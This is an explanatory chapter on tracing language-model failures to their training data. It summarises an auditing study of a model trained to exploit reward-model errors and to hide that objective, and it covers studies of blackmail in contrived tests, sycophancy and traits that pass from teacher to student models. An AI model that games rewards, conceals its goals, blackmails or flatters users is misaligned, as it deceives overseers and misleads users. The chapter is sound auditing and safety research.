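The third investigation was the only one in which anyone knew the right answer in advance. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it.

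The objective involved reward models, which are networks that learn to imitate human judgements and then score a language model's responses during reinforcement learning. The organisers generated documents describing 52 fictional errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained Claude on the documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors. It also began to exploit the other five, so it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it had read would score highly with reward models. The organisers also trained it to conceal this tendency.

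The main symptom was that the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself. This was one of the five errors the organisers had not rewarded, so the fine-tuning data contained no examples of it. The explanation was in the documents about reward models, which made up 0.01% of a sample of 4.5 million pieces of pretraining text. Three teams received this sample, the fine-tuning data and the model's parameters. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

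| Team | Access | What led to the documents | Researchers' total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters and data | Features from a sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
| 2 | Parameters and data | Features and prefilled responses | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled responses and keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Never found them | More than 70 |

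Team 1's only active researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features activated. One of them also activated on the planted documents, and reading those documents revealed the objective.

Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. The team found a feature that became active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, and then examined similar features. Eventually the team put several of these habits into one prompt, and the eighth most active feature led them to the documents.

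Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's response and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. One opening imitated private notes and ended with "I should remember not to mention". Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study, which it could look up in the training data. Before doing so, it found the planted documents through a luckier search for Carlos Mendoza, a fictional name from the fine-tuning data. The name also appeared in a planted document because language models tend to reuse the same invented names.

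Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours and never found their common cause. It could not rule out that somebody had trained the model to show each behaviour separately. The other teams could check this in the fine-tuning data.

The hours each team took are a poor guide to which tool works best. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which the organisers split after one member found the answer in 90 minutes. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple similarity search could have replaced Team 1's features. With the same sentence as the query, a planted document ranked 20th in the results. Features worked better when the researchers started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, because the example did not resemble any document about reward models.

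The planted documents stated the objective outright, which made the task easier than most real investigations. A behaviour that comes from many small influences, such as the sycophancy OLMo learned from its preference pairs, has no document that explains it. The task was harder in another way, because few real models have been specially trained to hide the cause of their behaviour.

The organisers could confirm the cause because they had planted it. They also trained models without the documents, and these showed the behaviours much less often, so the documents were necessary for most of the effect. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic established this for the text or reward they suspected.

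In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and made the result public. After the concealment training, their model hid its objective better than the original had, almost never revealing it even when an automated questioner already knew about it or prefilled the model's responses. However, one internal feature was active both when the model exploited an error and when it read the planted documents. The researchers did not ask new teams to investigate the model, so it is unclear whether anyone would have noticed this feature without knowing the answer.

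### What access an investigation needs

The investigators had different kinds of evidence, which determined the questions they could answer:

| Evidence | Goblins | Blackmail | Hidden objective, teams 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of real use | Yes | No, only test scenarios | No |
| Reward scores | Yes, for good and bad responses | Not used in the main comparisons | No, only a selection of high-scoring responses |
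| Training data | Searched the fine-tuning data | Knew what the safety training contained, but did not search the pretraining text | Searched a sample that included the cause |
| Versions from different stages | Tracked mentions during training | Compared several versions of a model | Final model only |
| New training runs | None reported | Many | None |

Usage records helped OpenAI find the conditions in which the goblins appeared, but to find out why, the company needed the responses from reinforcement learning and their scores. Users could see the goblins and read the instruction in Codex, but they could not inspect the reward.

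Anthropic could not have learned much about the blackmail from records of use, because the behaviour appeared in fictional tests. Instead, it trained many versions of a model and compared them. Removing the suspected text would have required new pretraining, which takes far more computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip.

Like Team 4, most people who use a commercial model can measure a failure, vary the prompt and propose a cause, but they cannot check the training data or rewards. Someone who studies an open model such as OLMo can check the data.

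A developer can also lose its own evidence by not saving it. Teams 1 to 3 received only the top-scoring quarter of the responses from reinforcement learning, so they could not have repeated OpenAI's comparison between high-scoring and low-scoring responses. To make that comparison, a developer has to keep the low-scoring responses too, along with their scores from each separate reward.

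## Testing a suspected cause by removing the data

The most direct way to test whether a suspected reward or text caused a failure is to retrain the model without it. If the diagnosis is right, the retrained model should fail less often. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported running this test on its own diagnosis. Retraining a large model can take weeks, while rerunning a corrected program may take seconds.

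### What a fair test needs

Removing any data changes a model, so a lower failure rate doesn't by itself show that the removed data caused the failures. The engineer also has to train a model with an equal amount of randomly chosen data removed and compare the two models' failure rates.

Rosser and Lee, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, give an example where the right answer was known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. It then gave bad answers to questions that had nothing to do with finance. They ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 6,000 each time, and retrained:

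| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Risky examples removed | Bad answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC (influence functions) | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Similarity of activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| A language model that read each example | 5,837 | 0% |

Bad answers fell by about a third after the examples EK-FAC selected were removed, but removing random examples achieved nearly three-quarters of that reduction, so most of it can't be credited to EK-FAC's selection. The table also shows that counting the bad examples a method catches can't replace retraining. Similarity of activations caught fewer of them than EK-FAC did, yet the model trained on the remaining data behaved much better than the one trained after EK-FAC's removals.

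Chance differences between training runs can make removed data look like the cause of a behavior when it isn't. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* used reinforcement learning to teach a small Qwen model to respond to one nonsense word, "frobnitz", with another, "QZXBT". Three runs that differed only in their random seed produced models that did this on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. If an engineer removed some data, retrained once and saw the rate fall from 100% to 40%, the drop might be due to chance alone.

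These three rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If an engineer trains n models with the suspect data and n without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 30 × √(2/n) points. As with failure rates, an 80% chance of detecting a real drop requires the drop to equal 2.8 standard errors. For a drop of 30 points, this gives:

n = 2 × (2.8 × 30/30)² ≈ 16

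So the engineer would need about 16 training runs of each kind. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but one run of each kind is clearly too few.

Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. The engineer trains the model with and without the suspect data, using the same seed so both versions start from the same parameters. Dai and Gifford (2024) did this with small image generators in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*. They also kept the training images in the same order and replaced each removed image with a black one, so the other images stayed in the same batches.

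The nonsense-word experiment gives an example of a confirmed cause. The software had given a bonus reward to some responses that contained "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, removing those responses lowered the rate at which the model produced the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds, while removing the same number of other responses made no difference on any seed. The test used only 20 prompts, so a 15-point drop is three prompts, but the contrast appeared on all three seeds. On the first seed, the model still produced the word about 65% of the time after the removal. Ten supervised examples had taught it the link before reinforcement learning began, so the rewarded responses caused only part of the behaviour.

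Finally, the engineer has to check whether removing the data damaged the model's other behaviours. In another of Rosser and Lee's experiments, one filter seemed to stop a model from bringing up ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism. But the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant, and it scored like a model without the fine-tuning on all the other behaviours too.

### Filtering ordinary habits

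The risky financial advice was easy to recognise and made up half the data. Rosser and Lee also tested behaviours that OLMo 3 7B seems to learn in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. To reduce computation, they used about 25,000 examples, 1% of the full dataset, and trained small added matrices instead of all the model's parameters.

Researchers studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of removing examples at random. Refusal was the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. For most of the others, no method did better than chance.

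Surprisingly, removing the suspected data sometimes leaves the behavior unchanged. Only about 0.2% of the training examples told anyone that their feelings or concerns were valid, but removing 10% of the examples did not make the model say so less often. Researchers also deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the retrained model used bold text in just as many answers.

Next, the researchers trained the model on coding problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, but refusals did not increase. When they added the examples ranked highest for refusal to this training data, the model began to refuse. Removing those examples had reduced refusals, so both tests support the conclusion that they contribute to refusal.

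Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant character. Its earlier training had included instructions and worked reasoning, and almost any fine-tuning on conversations or problems may be enough to bring the character out. As evidence, they found that the model behaved more like the fine-tuned version when they started its reasoning with "Okay,". The model may instead have learned each habit from small contributions across all the fine-tuning data. They lean towards the first explanation but say confirming it would take more work.

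Their fine-tuning was also much weaker than that of the published OLMo 3. Their model gave a usable answer, in the role of an assistant, 49% of the time, compared with 98% for OLMo 3. Filtering might work differently in full training.

### Sycophancy with no sycophantic examples

Blank and colleagues tested filtering in a case where it seemed more likely to work, because they had already traced OLMo 3's sycophancy to preference training. They used Goodfire's probe method, which had cut OLMo 2's harmful compliance by 63% when researchers removed 30,000 pairs. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect on OLMo 3's sycophancy.

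The data contained almost no sycophancy for a filter to find. Users corrected the model on a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 pairs, and the model did not give in to a user who was wrong in any of them. A language model classified 5.9% of accepted responses as agreeing with a view the user had expressed, compared with 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the accepted one only 10.6% of the time. Judging by their content, these pairs should make a model slightly less sycophantic.

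The researchers also tried the reverse of filtering, training a model on only the 25,000 pairs that seemed most likely to teach sycophancy. At best, this model was less than 3% more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so an engineer could randomly delete over 70% of the dataset without reducing the sycophancy.

Other researchers disagree about how much preference training matters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at each stage of training and concluded that much of their sycophancy was already present after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training often added little or none. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the responses people prefer are somewhat more validating on average, but that the largest differences often occur where agreement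 is appropriate.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests, since Blank and colleagues measured only whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The data also matters. They found that the original preference training of Tülu 3, another open model, slightly reduced sycophancy. When they rewrote the responses with the same large and small Qwen models that produced much of OLMo 3's data, sycophancy more than doubled. An engineer therefore can't assume that sycophancy in two models comes from the same training stage.

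### Traits that students learn from teachers

Developers often train one model, the student, on responses written by another, the teacher. This is called distillation. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda explain in *GhostBusters* (November 2026) that students can pick up unwanted traits even after researchers remove the documents that obviously show them. They cite Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed to students despite such filtering.

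Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigates two such traits in Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubted that the year was really 2026 and sometimes used blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers trained the version of Flash from before fine-tuning on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. Both traits persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared when the researchers used the original responses in OLMo's data, which other companies' models had written. Because the prompts were the same, the difference came from the responses.

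The team then looked for the prompts that mattered most. For the doubts about the date, these were 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were 540 prompts where a response involved role-play. The results of changing only these prompts were:

| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
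| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Still present |
| OLMo's data | Gemini | Absent |
| Gemini | OLMo's data | Present |

Dropping the prompts had almost no effect, but replacing their responses removed the trait. A likely reason is that the remaining Gemini responses contain milder versions of the same behaviour, so the student still learns it unless replacement responses train it to act differently.

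A replacement can therefore succeed by teaching something new, as Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs may have done, so the third row alone would be weak evidence about the cause. The last row is stronger because it shows that Gemini's responses to a small set of prompts were enough to produce the trait. For blackmail, however, role-play was only one of several sufficient causes, since many other small sets also increased it, including one of 89 prompts about harmful requests.

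Filtering can fail to keep a trait out of a model even when the training data has no visible connection with that trait. Anthropic describes subliminal learning, in which a student model learns a teacher model's traits from material such as number sequences, despite strict filtering. One example is a preference for owls (Nature Asia, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*, 2026). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect mainly to a single direction that the student learns to add to its activations.

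Subliminal learning normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not, so Google DeepMind doubts that subliminal learning explains their shared traits. Other kinds of hidden transfer may not have this limit. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained students on responses from a Qwen model that made up excuses for breaking rules. The students learned to do the same, even when trained only on its responses to dilemmas in which neither option broke a rule. The same happened with students from the Gemma and Llama families.

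### Attribution decay

These causes are hard to remove because many examples can have the same effect. Dai and Gifford studied a more general version of the problem in image generators, asking how much any single source in the training data affects a picture.

Retraining a model without each source in turn would take too long, so researchers built generators that made retraining unnecessary. Each generator combines many small models trained on different parts of the data. Suppose there are four small models and six artists, each of whose pictures go to a different pair of models: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, or 3 and 4. To remove the first artist, the researchers switch off models 1 and 2. Models 3 and 4 were not trained on that artist's work, but between them they were trained on everyone else's. With 22 models and each source in half of them, there are 705,432 possible combinations,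 enough to give every picture in a large dataset its own.

The researchers then generate a picture, remove one source and generate the picture again from the same random noise. They repeat this for every source and record the largest change, which they call the counterfactual radius. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the team trained 24 of these generators on datasets from 256 to more than 160,000 images. The radius shrank as the dataset grew, a pattern the team calls attribution decay. It followed an inverse power law, so if the exponent were one half, a dataset 100 times as large would have a radius one-tenth the size.

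Switching off models might itself have produced the pattern. To check, the team trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale, actually leaving data out, and found the same decay. The decay also persisted when they removed the same share of the data each time, so it did not occur simply because a single image makes up less of a larger dataset.

Dai argues that if removing any one piece of data leaves the picture unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the picture to any of them. There may therefore be no single responsible example for an engineer to find, however good the method, though the data may still have had an effect. In the 2024 version of the work, Dai and Gifford note that they did not test removing several sources together.

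Nobody knows yet whether attribution decays in the same way in large language models. The answer may depend on the output, since a fact that appears in only one document is probably easier to trace than a common phrase.

### When a ranking measures something else

Because retraining is expensive, an engineer will usually rely on an attribution method to choose which data to remove. The method may score well for reasons that have nothing to do with the behaviour. BehaviorTrace, the set of tests released with *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, includes a control that uses only the size of the gradients. The table shows the share of top-ranked responses that had really received the planted bonus:

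| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The control did so well because of how this kind of reinforcement learning adjusts rewards. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and the software subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. If one response gets a bonus of 8 and the others get 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 3.46, so the adjusted rewards are 1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for the rest. The bonus therefore produced large gradients wherever it applied. Among the early steps in which the model learned anything, every method was within 0.03 of chance.

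This experiment could not have separated the responses within a step, because it recorded one gradient for all of them. A further experiment recorded each response's gradient separately, and corrected for how fluent the model found the text, since fluency alone predicted which responses contained the word. In the results below, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
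|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Seed 1 alone appears to show that the direction of the gradient reveals the responsible responses and its size does not. Seed 0 suggests the opposite. Even with the same trained model, generating a new batch of responses for seed 1 lowered the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

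One result did hold on all three seeds. The gradient for the word "QZXBT" alone, measured where the word occurred in real responses, pointed towards the behaviour. The other words obscured this signal in the gradient for a whole response.

### Suppressing words instead of removing documents

A smaller unit also helped researchers make a language model less toxic. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried the standard approach. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, used influence functions to rank the training examples by their effect on toxic outputs, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model became 21% worse on perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

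The researchers saw two problems with these rankings. Common words unrelated to toxicity, such as "the", can get high scores, and a document's total score can hide a few toxic words. Suppose one toxic token has an influence of +5 and 999 harmless tokens have −0.01 each. The total is 5 − 9.99 = −4.99, so the document seems to make the model less toxic.

IF-Guide scores each token separately. If g_toxic and g_safe are the average gradients of the loss on toxic and harmless outputs, the score of a token t is:

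score(t) = (g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(t)

Subtracting g_safe largely cancels out words common in both kinds of text. The method then selects tokens from the top 1% of scores, starting with documents that contain many of them, and includes neighboring tokens. It stops once it has selected 2% of the training text.

Instead of deleting these tokens, IF-Guide penalises the model for predicting them. If p(t) is the probability that the model gives to token t, the new loss is:

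loss = −Σ log p(t) over ordinary tokens + λ·Σ log p(t) over selected tokens

With λ = 1, training raises the probability of ordinary tokens and lowers that of the selected ones. To measure toxicity, the team generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and scored them from 0 to 1:

| Model and training | Highest toxicity score per prompt, average | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
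|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, unchanged data | 0.557 | 56.0% | 25.84 |
| Pythia-160M, toxic documents filtered by a classifier | 0.339 | 30.4% | 25.63 |
| Pythia-160M, IF-Guide | 0.101 | 5.4% | 26.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, unchanged data | 0.584 | 59.3% | 17.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxic documents filtered by a classifier | 0.371 | 35.0% | 17.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IF-Guide | 0.127 | 8.5% | 23.01 |

In the four models the team trained from scratch, IF-Guide cut toxicity to between about a tenth and a quarter of its original level, depending on the model and the measure. Perplexity rose by only 4% for Pythia-160M but by 29% for Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers think the larger increase is due to the small amount of training data. Using IF-Guide to fine-tune existing models raised perplexity by at most 0.5%.

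The classifier rows show that influence functions were a poor way to choose whole documents to remove. Removing documents chosen by an ordinary toxicity classifier reduced toxicity more than removing half the data by influence, without worsening perplexity.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that a successful change to the data does not confirm the explanation that motivated it. IF-Guide is an example, because its penalty teaches the model to avoid certain words, which goes further than removing their influence. Setting λ to 0 would leave the selected tokens out of the loss, which would test more directly whether they caused the toxicity. Matlin and colleagues also note that all the models compared across sizes learned from the same web text, so it is unclear whether the method would select useful tokens in other data. It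 is also unclear whether the method beats a token classifier that needs little compute, once the compute for the influence scores is included.

### Testing groups, sources and rewards

Training data may still explain a failure even if no single example matters, because removing one example, removing a thousand and replacing a whole source are different tests. Matlin and colleagues warn that the effect of a group is not the sum of its documents' scores, so a low score for every document does not rule out a large effect for all of them together.

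Blank and colleagues went on to test whole sources. Besides reversing the labels on OLMo 3's data, they trained 15 models on preference pairs written by different combinations of source models. If s_A is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the accepted responses and s_R is the rate of the one that wrote the rejected responses, they used this quantity to predict the trained model's sycophancy:

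ln(s_A/s_R)

The log ratio of the two source models' sycophancy is 0 when they are equally sycophantic, about 3.1 for the Qwen models in OLMo 3's data (a ratio of 22.5), and −3.1 when their roles are reversed. It accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy among the trained models. Training a model to imitate only the accepted responses produced less than half the increase in sycophancy, so the contrast between the two sources also mattered.

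This is good evidence for a diffuse cause, because the researchers changed the suspected source many times and the behaviour changed with it. It also suggests that developers could repair the fault by taking accepted and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. The evidence covers only student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy.

An engineer can test a reward in the same way, by repeating reinforcement learning without it. This would also have helped with OpenAI's goblins, since either the Nerdy reward or the reused responses in the fine-tuning data could have sustained the habit. Four training runs would separate their effects: one with both, one without the reward, one without the reused responses, and one without either. If the goblins disappeared only in the last run, either cause would be enough to sustain the habit, and an engineer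 who removed them one at a time would wrongly rule out both.

Testing larger units has drawbacks. Two source models differ in many ways, so replacing one with the other may remove a failure without showing which difference mattered. Removing a large dataset may also remove useful abilities. Engineers also have to guess which groups to test, as Google DeepMind's team did for most of its sets of prompts. A behaviour that appears after training on coding problems alone may have no removable cause in the fine-tuning data. In that case, the engineer can test an earlier stage of training, or add examples of the desired behaviour and treat the original cause as unknown.

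### A checklist for the retraining test

1. Before training, write down how to measure the failure and how far it should fall if the diagnosis is right.
2. Plant some bad examples in a copy of the data and check that the attribution method can find them. Compare its ranking with a simple one, such as gradient size or the verdict of a language model that reads each example.
3. From the same checkpoint, train one version on all the data, one without the suspect data, and one without an equal amount of random data. If possible, fill the gaps with neutral examples so that the amount of training stays the same.
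4. Use the same seeds for every version, and run enough of them to tell the expected drop from chance. Report every seed.
5. Test general abilities and related behaviours, and read some of the answers. A model that has become worse at everything may also fail less often.
6. Add the suspect data to a clean dataset and check whether the failure appears.
7. If removal changes nothing, replace the suspect responses instead of dropping them, then test whole datasets, source models, training stages and rewards. Test likely causes together as well as separately.
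8. Before using the repair on another model or dataset, repeat the test there.
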